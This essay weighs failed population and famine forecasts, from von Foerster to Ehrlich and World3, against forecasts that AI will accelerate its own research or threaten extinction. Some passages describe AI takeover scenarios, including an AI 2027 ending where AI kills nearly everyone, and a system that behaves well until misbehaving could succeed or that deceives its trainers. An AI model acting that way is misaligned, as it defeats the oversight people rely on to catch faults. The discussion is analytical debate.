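The simple model assumes that population catches up with technology at once, but people can have only so many children. As invention sped up, births could not keep pace, and incomes rose until people began to have fewer children. Population growth then slowed, ending the hyperbolic trend, and famine played little part. The Argentine broadcaster Canal 26 also lists better education and the move to cities among the reasons families became smaller.

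A more general equation in Kremer's paper makes it possible to see how much this change mattered:

new technology per year = g·L^ψ·A^φ

ψ measures how much additional people add to invention, and φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders it. Kremer derives rough values of 1.2 for ψ and 0.4 for φ from modern growth rates and the historical record. In the Malthusian age, with α at one third, L rises with the cube of A, so new technology per year is proportional to A raised to the power 3 × 1.2 + 0.4, which is 4. Growth accelerates whenever this exponent is greater than 1. When population stops responding to technology, the exponent falls to 0.4. Doubling the level of technology then raises yearly invention by only 32 per cent, so growth slows unless the number of researchers increases for some other reason.

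### Buying researchers

In his 2019 essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that the demographic transition had cancelled the singularity, the point at which a growth curve reaches infinity. Discoveries still made the world richer, but greater wealth no longer led to more people, so the number of discoverers stopped growing at its old pace. Alexander asked whether AI could restart the earlier acceleration.

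AI systems that do research could restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers, because companies can spend money to build more of them without people having to want larger families. Their discoveries would raise output, which would pay for more of these systems and lead to more discoveries.

Alexander dated the break to about 1960, which is roughly right for the growth rate, though the population stayed above the curve until the 1990s. His argument is better than a simple extrapolation because it identifies what failed and what could replace it. But it assumes that AI systems could do enough of the research and that more research would keep yielding enough discoveries, and the history of population cannot confirm either assumption.

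Companies have begun to buy research labour by paying for AI. An OpenAI chart described by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from near zero in February 2026 to roughly 600 dollars in late August. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading laboratories will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code by hand to using agents that can write entire files. But a researcher who uses far more AI does not necessarily make proportionally more discoveries.

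### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or computers. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their test has the same form as the one for Kremer's exponents. Progress accelerates if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, counting all its later effects, raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, and slows down if it raises the pace by less.

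They measure algorithms by efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The condition for acceleration is then

(return to research) × r × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 comes from past models, whose scores rose by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in computing. The remaining term, r, is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point on the index, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

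Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive. Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers had recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. To meet the 15 per cent threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

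The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's labour is only part of what research requires, so 9 per cent may overstate the average. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and an average over sixteen points would hide a recent jump. In a research note from METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the economists who wrote the paper call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

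The conclusion also depends on the growth rates used. One estimate in the paper puts recent algorithmic progress at tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. If algorithms improved threefold but research effort grew ninefold, the threshold would double to 31 per cent. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers companies should publish, but it is too sensitive to its inputs to settle whether the loop has already closed.

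### What could break the loop again

The easiest discoveries may run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly and then have little to add. A step that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency, however many AI researchers work on it.

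AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use 1 unit of computing, and AI can improve only the second. If it makes the second ten times as efficient, the total falls from 2 to 1.1. Even if the second needed no computing, the total would still be 1. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stall because the first process had not improved.

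The need to run experiments could limit runaway AI growth. By one estimate, 90 per cent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. A million AI researchers with brilliant ideas would have to wait for computers to test them. Some algorithms also help only at a large scale, so better ideas might help little until companies build more hardware. Shortages of good data could also slow growth.

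In Alexander's chain, the proceeds of AI can relieve the hardware shortage by paying for more hardware. The 15 per cent threshold leaves this out because it assumes a fixed supply of computers, so AI progress could fall short of the threshold and still accelerate with new investment. Cunningham and colleagues provide a formula that includes money. If each point on the index yields 9 per cent more research, the research loop has a little over half the required strength under their formula. To make up the rest, each point would have to add at most about 7 per cent to the funds for computing.

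We do not know whether AI can sustain this loop through its own earnings. Computing is growing fast. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total stock of computing for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. But investors have paid for much of this because of what they expect AI to earn, and it may earn less. A loop that runs through sales, factories and power stations would also be slower than one inside a laboratory. Local opposition can slow it further. In the United States, such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

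### Two kinds of curve

A graph of AI progress can look like the population curve without having the same cause. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year. Both rates are roughly constant, so the growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic. Together they imply a gain of about 17 points a year on Epoch's index, even without AI speeding up research. Rapid progress alone is therefore poor evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. Better evidence would be a growth rate that kept rising while companies added no more staff or computers.

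The resemblance is closer in some forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Alexander and three others, follows an imaginary company whose AI agents speed up its own research until they far surpass people. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. A forecast published alongside it projects the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and one version assumes that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the curve reaches infinity after fifty months.

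An infinite population is physically impossible, so the 1960 curve had to fail at some point. A forecast that AI will complete tasks of infinite length is less absurd, because it could simply mean that an AI handles a task of any length as well as a person would. That could happen without any physical quantity becoming infinite. But computing power, chips and electricity are all limited, and those limits would constrain a growing AI industry.

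The two cases also differ in who can slow the growth. Population growth slowed because millions of parents preferred smaller families, and no company stood to lose by it. AI developers profit from completing the feedback loop that drives AI growth, so they will look for ways around anything that slows it. But the few leading developers depend on a small number of chip makers and large power supplies. A government could interrupt their growth far more easily than it could persuade the world's parents to change the size of their families.

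Von Foerster had population estimates for about a hundred generations, and the equation still failed to predict a change that began within a few years of its publication. Forecasters who expect AI to accelerate itself have only a few years of relevant measurements. In August 2025, forecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029.

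### World3 and *AI 2027*

Ben Recht, a computer scientist who teaches a course on forecasting, compares *AI 2027* with a different population model, World3, the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) argues that computer models make predictions of doom seem objective. Recht regards World3 as a more elaborate version of Paul Ehrlich's famine forecasts, and he sees the same faith in charts and exponential curves among people who warn about AI. He objects that such models turn political choices into technical questions that most people are not allowed to discuss.

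A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3 for the Club of Rome. The model simulates how population, food production, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources affect one another. Suppose industry has 100 factories and 5 wear out each year. If the economy builds 10 new ones, industry grows by 5 per cent. As the richest ores and oil fields run out, extraction takes a growing share of what the factories produce. Once the economy can build only 4 new factories a year, industry shrinks. Farms lose some of their machinery and fertiliser, food production falls, and more people die.

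In the standard Malthusian model, a population approaches its limit and stays there, but in World3 it can overshoot because changes take time to have an effect. Pollution builds up for years before it does its worst damage, and a young population keeps growing after families become smaller. Industry and population can therefore rise well above the level the world can sustain, and then collapse.

The team ran the model under different assumptions. In the "business as usual" scenario, which continues historical trends, the world economy collapses during the twenty-first century. If the supply of resources is twice as large, pollution causes the collapse instead. With very rapid technological progress, the decline is milder. In a fourth scenario, people give up growth in consumption in favour of health, education and cleaner production, and the world stabilises.

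*The Limits to Growth* did not predict that civilisation would collapse before 2000, as Turner (2008) points out, though readers often remember it that way. Turner found that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the main features of its business-as-usual scenario. In *Update to limits to growth*, Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios with newer data, using the 2004 version of the model, as she explains in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*. The scenarios with doubled resources and with rapid technical progress matched most closely, and the stabilised world matched least well. But for several variables the scenarios hardly diverge until after 2020, so the data could not yet show whether a collapse was coming. Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model to fit recent data better and still found a collapse, with most variables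 peaking higher and a few years later.

World3 is therefore a poor example of a refuted forecast, but it has not been confirmed either. A model can match decades of growth and still be wrong about when or whether growth will end, as the 1960 equation was. Recht's comparison works best as a warning against trusting a model just because it fits past data.

Recht's second criticism of *AI 2027* is more original. People who warn about AI ask for credit when their forecasts come true, but he says they took those forecasts from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, whose companies have trillions of dollars to carry out their plans. He calls the scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". Someone who repeats a company's plans doesn't earn credit for foresight when the company carries them out.

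This is a fair reason to give forecasters less credit for predicting that companies would build larger data centres and AI that writes code, but it doesn't make the predictions less likely to come true. No organisation was trying to raise the population to 27 billion, whereas several of the world's richest companies are trying to automate AI research. If Recht is right about their intentions, the failure of earlier population forecasts is weaker evidence that AI forecasts will fail too. Limits on experiments and hardware can still slow the work, so even a plan with enormous funding may take much longer than its backers hope.

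Recht goes further and says the companies want a machine god that will either kill us or keep us as pets. The companies' documents do not support this. Anthropic warns in its account of automated research that AI capable of building its successors could increase the risk that people lose control of it. The growth in *AI 2027* may well be a company plan, but the catastrophe in one of its endings is a prediction of what would happen if the plan succeeded.

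## Failed famine forecasts as a reason to discount AI warnings

Recht is one of many critics who compare people who warn about AI with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose book *The Population Bomb* made him the most famous neo-Malthusian of the twentieth century. Ehrlich's death on 13 March 2026, at age 93, prompted a new round of articles about what he got wrong. Critics use his record to argue that forecasts of catastrophe ignore adaptation and usually fail, that people believe them for social reasons, and that acting on them does harm. How well these arguments apply to AI depends partly on what Ehrlich forecast and why it didn't happen.

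### What Ehrlich forecast

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) begins with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." In the first edition, Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments started, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions changed the date (Cambridge Blog, 2017), and the 1971 text reads "the 1970s and 1980s".

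His argument was close to Malthus's. The populations of most poor countries were doubling every 20 to 35 years. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food, roads, power supply and number of doctors in that time just to stay as poor as it is. Ehrlich believed that food production was already falling behind. He knew about the demographic transition but saw "no sign" of it in poor countries. He compared people who took heart from a falling birth rate to someone who decides spring is coming because 22 December is two degrees warmer than the day before.

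Ehrlich also calculated that if the world's population kept doubling every 35 years, it would reach 60 million billion in about 900 years, or a hundred people for every square yard of the Earth's surface. He called the assumption absurd and used it only to show that growth has to stop at some point. It certainly does, but the calculation doesn't show when, or whether famine or smaller families will stop it. To forecast famine within twenty years, he also had to claim that farmers could not keep up with population growth during that time.

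Some of his other forecasts were more extreme. The revised edition of the book predicts at least ten million deaths from starvation in each year of the 1970s. In 1970 he forecast 100 to 200 million a year for the next ten years, as quoted in Angry Bear's *Paul Ehrlich and me* (2026). That would have been one to two billion deaths in a world of 3.7 billion people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), he said in 1971 that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000, and he expected the United States to be rationing water by 1974 and food by 1980.

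### What happened instead

Ehrlich was fairly close on population. Doubling in 35 years would have taken it from 3.7 billion in 1970 to 7.4 billion in 2005, when it was actually about 6.5 billion. He was wrong mainly about food. The Hoover Institution reports that average daily consumption in poor countries rose 37 per cent, from 1,932 calories per person in 1961 to 2,650 in 1998. Even if the population of those countries only doubled in that time, their total food consumption must have risen about 2.7-fold. The malnourished share of their population fell from 45 per cent in 1949 to about 18 per cent.

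The main reason was the green revolution, as The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) explains. Plant breeders had developed short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, and farmers who grew them with fertiliser and irrigation harvested far more from the same land. Birth rates also fell, from about five children per woman in the 1960s to about 2.5, but lower birth rates take decades to slow population growth, so they did little to prevent famine in the 1970s. They matter more for the future, and Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) notes that fertility is now below the replacement rate of 2.1 in over half of all countries.

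Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere in the 1970s and 1980s killed millions of people rather than hundreds of millions, and the world's death rate fell. War or bad government caused much of the starvation. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that democracies with a free press almost never suffer long famines, since voters punish governments that let people starve. If he is right, population and harvest figures alone were not enough to predict famine, even if Ehrlich's had been correct.

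Some neo-Malthusians think Ehrlich's critics use too narrow a test. In *Population crash*, Schade and Pimentel (2009) argue that famine was once sudden and regional but is now global and continuous, with half of humanity short of calories, protein or vitamins and minerals. A United Nations report did count 925 million people in constant hunger in 2010. But Ehrlich forecast mass death and a rising death rate, which is different from chronic malnutrition that affects a shrinking share of the population.

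### The bet with Julian Simon

Julian Simon, an American economist, thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper. In 1980 Ehrlich accepted his challenge to bet on it. A resource that is running out should become more expensive, so they bet on the prices of five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible losses had no limit.

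In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because metals that had cost $1,000 in 1980 now cost about $424 in 1980 dollars.

The result of the bet depended on the decade, though people often cite it as proof that Simon was right about resources. RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature, He Was Wicked* (2026), which is otherwise scathing about Ehrlich, notes that Ehrlich would have won a bet that ran from 1970 to 1980. Metal prices rise in booms and fall in recessions, and ten years is too short to separate these swings from lasting scarcity. The bet also did not test the famine forecast, because Simon could have lost it even if food had been plentiful.

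### Do forecasts of catastrophe usually fail?

The simplest argument from Ehrlich's record is that AI warnings sound like his and will turn out the same way. McKenzie (2023), in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, opens with Ehrlich's prediction about population: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." A reader might mistake this for Yudkowsky on AI, and McKenzie, writing for Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, is confident that Yudkowsky will prove just as wrong. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, lists the population bomb with peak oil and other catastrophes that it says never occurred.

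Scott Alexander replied to this kind of argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after reading a long thread that used past fears of coffee to suggest that AI would be harmless too. He called the argument the "coffeepocalypse" and compared it to saying that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He argued that everyone already knows some fears were baseless, so one more example should hardly change anybody's mind, especially if the person who offers it went looking for baseless fears.

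Although several examples might remind readers that people worry too much in general, Alexander points out that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, an addictive painkiller. Anyone who relies on the rule that alarms are usually false would have to show that needless panic is more common than neglected danger, and he doubts that anyone has. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Rutherford's error does not show that superintelligent AI is possible, any more than the coffee story shows that it is safe.

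A simple formula shows how much depends on the choice of examples. If s out of n past forecasts came true and we know nothing else about the next one, a traditional estimate of its chance is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Twenty failures and no successes give 1/22, or about 5 per cent. Adding three forecasts that came true raises the estimate to 4/25, or 16 per cent. Alexander thinks such forecasts exist. He says that somebody predicted the mass deaths from the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS, but he does not say who. One of the failures listed in the CSIS article is also doubtful. A pundit said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, and the article objects that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. The pundit's number was too high, but a deadly pandemic did begin within about a year.

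These estimates wrongly treat all forecasts of disaster as equally good. Ehrlich's failure is a reason to scrutinize anyone who predicts catastrophe with great confidence, and The NESS recommends doing so with his own later forecasts, which it says his earlier errors make doubtful but do not refute. Someone who has examined the premises of the AI risk argument has better evidence about AI than the failure of a book on food supply. A reader who has no time to examine them may reasonably give more weight to the record of past forecasts. But if that record leaves even a 5 per cent chance that an extinction warning is right, it does not justify ignoring the warning.

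### Extinctions that nobody could record

Some critics base the argument on extinction rather than famine. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* says that forecasters should begin with base rates, as insurers do. It puts the base rate of human extinction at zero and concludes that any estimate of the danger from technology should start there.

People can only ever record that an extinction warning failed, because no one would be left to record that it came true. If experts on each of 1,000 planets issue ten extinction warnings, and each warning has a one in ten chance of being right, about 350 planets will survive all ten (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35). Historians on every one of those planets will report that all ten warnings were false, and so will historians on planets where the warnings never had any basis.

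Philosophers disagree about what the historians should conclude. Some argue that the historians have learned nothing, because they could not have observed any other result. Others argue that their survival is some evidence that their planet is safe, because all 1,000 safe planets still have historians and only about 350 of the dangerous ones do. Even on the second view, ten failed warnings raise the odds of safety only about threefold, which is far from showing that the risk is zero.

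The argument that nobody would survive to see an extinction forecast come true does not excuse Ehrlich's failed forecasts, because a famine leaves many survivors to record it. A nuclear war would probably leave some too, so eighty years without one is evidence that the risk is low, though weaker evidence than it looks. If the risk were 1 per cent every year, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of avoiding a nuclear war for eighty years.

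The long survival of the human species is good evidence that natural disasters rarely cause extinction. But for nearly all of that time there were no computers, let alone AI systems more capable than people. A base rate from those years therefore provides almost no evidence about how dangerous such systems would be.

### Were the old alarms partly right?

A third reply is that the old alarms had some basis. The blogger Algon33 goes through the usual examples of foolish fears and finds that many partly came true. Textile machines put textile workers out of work, and writing led people to memorise fewer long poems. Kings feared that coffee houses would help to spread revolution, and they did, as Alexander also notes. People who met in coffee houses contributed to the French Revolution.

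Algon33 adds that the alarmists got many details wrong, that society did not collapse, and that the benefits were usually worth the losses. He admits that this last judgement depends on his values, and that people who loved the old ways might disagree. With those qualifications the claim is reasonable, but it offers little support for a warning of extinction. Almost any vague alarm about a major change will prove partly right, because major changes always hurt somebody. If AI warnings are right only to the same degree, people will lose jobs, skills and perhaps political stability, but most of them will survive.

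Judged by the same generous standard, Ehrlich would be partly right. In a later defence of *The Population Bomb*, quoted in the encyclopedia article on the book, the Ehrlichs conceded that their scenarios "were way off, especially in their timing", but said that these had dealt with problems people needed to think about, such as famine and water shortages. Those problems did deserve attention, but that does not make a forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths any more accurate.

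### Why people believe in the end of the world

Critics also try to explain why people believe such forecasts, whether or not they are true. McKenzie thinks evolution has made people prone to see doom where there is none. James Pethokoukis, an American writer who favours faster technological progress, points to publicity as a cause in *America's worst public intellectual, RIP* (2026), an obituary of Ehrlich for his newsletter Faster, Please! Ehrlich appeared about twenty times on *The Tonight Show* between 1968 and 1981, when it was one of the most popular programmes on American television. Pethokoukis asks readers to imagine that the show still had an audience of 10 or 15 million and that Yudkowsky was a guest once or twice a year for a decade. He is unsure whether this would change public opinion about AI, but he does not think it would reassure people like himself.

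Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026, looks for a historical pattern in fears of catastrophe, from nuclear war and pollution to overpopulation, global warming and AI. The fear that technology would destroy civilisation first won a mass following right after the First World War, when writers across the West began to warn that the next war might end civilisation. In the nineteenth century, some intellectuals had worried that Britain's coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it, but the public took almost no notice.

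If Palladium has the dates right, evolution cannot be the whole explanation, because human nature was the same in 1860 as in 1920. Something about the twentieth century must have made people more likely to believe in a technological apocalypse. Palladium suggests that the First World War was such a shock because many people had thought humanity was leaving war behind.

This case counts against using the pattern to discount AI warnings. Some people who feared the next war predicted that aircraft would bomb cities indiscriminately. They overestimated how much the bombing would achieve, but air forces did bomb cities, and the Second World War killed tens of millions of people. The fear was popular and emotional and had an obvious psychological cause, yet it was partly justified. Palladium itself says that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from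 the pattern.

The pattern does show that the popularity of a frightening idea is poor evidence for it, if such ideas can spread as easily when false as when true. This removes one reason to believe AI warnings but gives no reason to reject them. The CSIS article goes further, stating that people who call AI an existential threat are wrong and then discussing only why they say it. That explanation would be useful once someone had shown that they are wrong.

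Money may also influence who gives warnings. A company that says its models could outwit people and cripple vital infrastructure is also telling governments and investors how powerful its models are. This is a reason to treat its claims with caution, but it doesn't apply to critics such as Yudkowsky, who have no product to advertise and want the companies to stop.

### Trends that stop, and warnings that help to stop them

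Ehrlich extended a trend and gave too little weight to how people would respond. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook calls this the "Fallacy of the Uninterrupted Trend" and finds it in old forecasts that the world would run out of oil. He thinks Elon Musk makes the same mistake in reverse when he worries that falling birth rates will never level off. In the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall similarly says that the inventors of the 1960 population equation turned temporary demographic changes into universal laws. McKenzie concludes that people can innovate their way out of scarcity.

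The failed famine forecasts are a strong objection to any forecast that simply extends a graph of AI progress. They have less force against the argument that an AI with an open-ended goal would take resources people need, because that argument does not rely on a trend. It does assume that somebody will build such an AI, and progress could stall first. But the objection also applies to anyone who expects AI to stay safe because each model so far has been easier to control than the last, since that forecast extends a trend too.

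Adaptation worked against famine because shortages gave people a warning and a reason to respond. A bad harvest raises the price of grain. Farmers then plant more, governments import food, and scientists get money for research, while most people are still alive. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expect something similar with AI. They point out that engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by building them and correcting what went wrong. In their view, OpenAI did the same between GPT-1 and GPT-5, whose behaviour is much easier to control. They expect AI systems to pass through a long stage in which they are strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over.

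Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method fails once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Before then, engineers can study its faults and correct them. Afterwards, a single fault could be fatal, so whatever they learned on weaker systems has to work the first time on a stronger one. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. If progress is gradual, engineers will at least get practice on systems that are nearly as capable. But gradual progress does not guarantee that faults will show, because a system might behave well until misbehaving had a real chance of success. The comparison with food therefore depends on whether there will be enough warning before AI's worst failures, as rising grain prices gave warning of shortages.

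Warnings can also be part of the adaptation. On 12 and 13 November 2026, the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, held a conference to mark the day on which the world's population would become infinite according to the 1960 equation. In *Doomsday Conference* (2026), the institute promised to discuss both the value of such forecasts and the nonsense in them, including "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), an Economist report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, describes the debate.

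Speakers there gave examples of warnings that had helped to prevent what they predicted. Alarm about acid rain and the ozone layer, along with growing evidence of damage, led governments to limit the pollution responsible. Governments imposed lockdowns in response to models of the Covid-19 pandemic, which helped to prevent the worst outcomes the models had predicted. Someone who later compared those predictions with the death toll might call the modellers alarmists. According to the report, a warning is most likely to do good if it describes a credible danger and a way to avoid it. One speaker, Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, worried more that AI would worsen existing problems such as surveillance and inequality than that it would bring about a sudden end.

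Ehrlich could hardly claim that his warning prevented the famines he predicted. The green revolution had begun before his book came out, so the book did not start it. The population then grew almost as fast as he expected, so the warning cannot have prevented famine by slowing population growth. He had also said that hundreds of millions would die despite any emergency programme, which ruled out in advance the success he would be claiming.

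Anyone who credits a warning with preventing a disaster should be able to name what people did because of it and how that reduced the danger. This is easy for the ozone layer, because governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it. If AI causes no catastrophe in the next twenty years, people who warned about it will have to point to something equally definite, or their critics will be right to say that nothing needed preventing.

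### The harm that followed

The most serious charge against Ehrlich is that people acted on ideas like his. In the opening pages of his book, he called for population control in the United States, preferably through a change in values, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He went further abroad, proposing to press India to sterilise men who already had what he considered enough children, and to send American helicopters and surgical instruments to help (Demsas, 2026, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*).

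Many governments took drastic measures to limit births. India forcibly sterilised men in the mid-1970s. According to the journalist Charles Mann, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, health workers' pay in Egypt, Tunisia, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan depended on how many contraceptive coils they inserted, and helicopter crews in the Philippines threw birth-control pills out over remote villages. Mann also reports that doctors sterilised millions of people in Mexico, Bolivia, Peru, Indonesia and Bangladesh, often under pressure and in unsafe conditions. China limited most families to one child until 2015. Breakthrough Journal cites an estimate that this policy led to 20 million "missing girls", largely because families aborted or killed daughters in the hope of a son.

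It is hard to say how much of this Ehrlich caused. Breakthrough Journal says he inspired the Chinese policy, and Mann's article, republished in Air & Space Magazine as *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, says the book set off a wave of repression around the world. But India had run a state family-planning programme since 1952, and many other people shared his fears. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse blames a wider movement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises his argument that international agencies promoted birth control so hard in the 1970s that they made food aid conditional on it.

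McKenzie fears that AI warnings will lead to similar harm. In March 2023, Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months. McKenzie objects that a pause would kill people who could have been saved by drugs discovered with the help of AI. Yudkowsky went much further than the letter, calling on governments to track every sale of the chips used for AI and to be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

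A pause in AI development would restrict a few companies, and governments could lift it, whereas forced sterilisation violates people's bodies and is often permanent. An airstrike on another country's data centre would be closer to the sterilisation programmes, since it would use force on the basis of a forecast and could start a war.

One could answer McKenzie by comparing the number of lives at stake. With about 8 billion people alive, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives on average. A pause that did this would be justified even if it delayed drugs that would have saved 100,000 people. But nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of extinction, and the same reasoning could have persuaded Ehrlich, since almost any programme seems justified if hundreds of millions are about to starve. Large stakes make it more important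 to choose measures that would be tolerable if the forecast proved wrong.

*Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) offers a way to judge when to rely on a prediction. Pielke and his colleagues studied ten kinds of prediction, including earthquakes, floods and acid rain, and concluded that decision makers should rely on predictions when they know how accurate such predictions have been, have experience using them, see the results soon, have few alternatives, and understand what each choice would lead to. Weather forecasts meet all five conditions. The 1960 population forecast met none, and a forecast that AI will cause human extinction does little better.

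When a prediction fails these tests, Pielke recommends finding policies that do not depend on it. In Parkfield, California, seismologists gave a 95 per cent chance of an earthquake within a certain period. It did not come, but the town and the scientists had used the time to prepare, which made Parkfield safer. In Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1997, forecasters expected the Red River to reach a record 49 feet. Residents felt safe because they had survived 48.8 feet in 1979. The river rose to 54 feet and did 2 billion dollars' worth of damage. The error was normal for such forecasts, but nobody had made the margin of error clear. For AI, this reasoning favours measures such as better security and emergency plans, which would be useful under many forecasts.

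### What would count against the AI warnings?

McKenzie asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong, if the world had not ended by then, and predicts that he will never admit it. Such a date is of limited use if the forecaster only postpones it. Ehrlich's critics disagree about whether Ehrlich did any better. Angry Bear values his forecasts because they were specific enough for readers to check, while Breakthrough Journal calls his whole project "invulnerable to falsification". Both are partly right, because his forecasts failed in public but he did not give up the theory behind them. In 2023 he answered criticism of a television interview with a tweet, which the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* quotes. He wrote that if he was always wrong then so was science, since his work had passed peer review, and that he had made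 some mistakes "but no basic ones".

People who warn about AI have sometimes given dates, usually with a qualification. Yudkowsky once said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they will start in about 2027 or 2028. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) puts Ehrlich's 1970 forecast next to a warning from former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Because of their qualifications, neither Yudkowsky's statement nor Coxon's will be strictly false if humanity is still alive in 2030.

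AI warnings are still open to criticism. A 10 per cent chance of extinction every year implies a 35 per cent chance that humanity survives ten years, 12 per cent for twenty and 4 per cent for thirty. Each year without extinction should therefore slightly lower confidence in that estimate, and thirty such years should lower it a great deal. But many of the warnings are conditional. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concerns what would happen if somebody built a superintelligent AI with methods like today's. Years that pass without anyone building one are not evidence against that claim, though they may be evidence against a forecast that superintelligence would arrive soon.

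Forecasters can commit to a date by betting on it, but a person who bets on extinction cannot collect after winning, so the sceptic has to pay first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky 100 dollars, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back 200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet partly meets McKenzie's demand for a date, though the sum is too small to show much about how strongly either man holds his view. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues has offered to bet up to 10,000 dollars against early dates for advanced AI.

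Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize and so have a stake in the debate, raise a deeper objection. They accept that nobody can show them a hostile superintelligent AI before one exists, but they think a sound theory should also predict something about weaker systems. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares explain every result only after it is known. If a chatbot is friendly, for example, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone.

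Readers of the essay defended the warnings by arguing that some dangers follow logically from what a very capable system could do. A weak system may be unable to deceive its trainers, so its honesty shows little about a stronger one. They also complained that when researchers produce bad behaviour in a test, critics dismiss the test as artificial. The complaint is fair if critics demand evidence and then reject every kind they could get. But defenders of the theory still need to make predictions about systems that can already deceive people in small ways.

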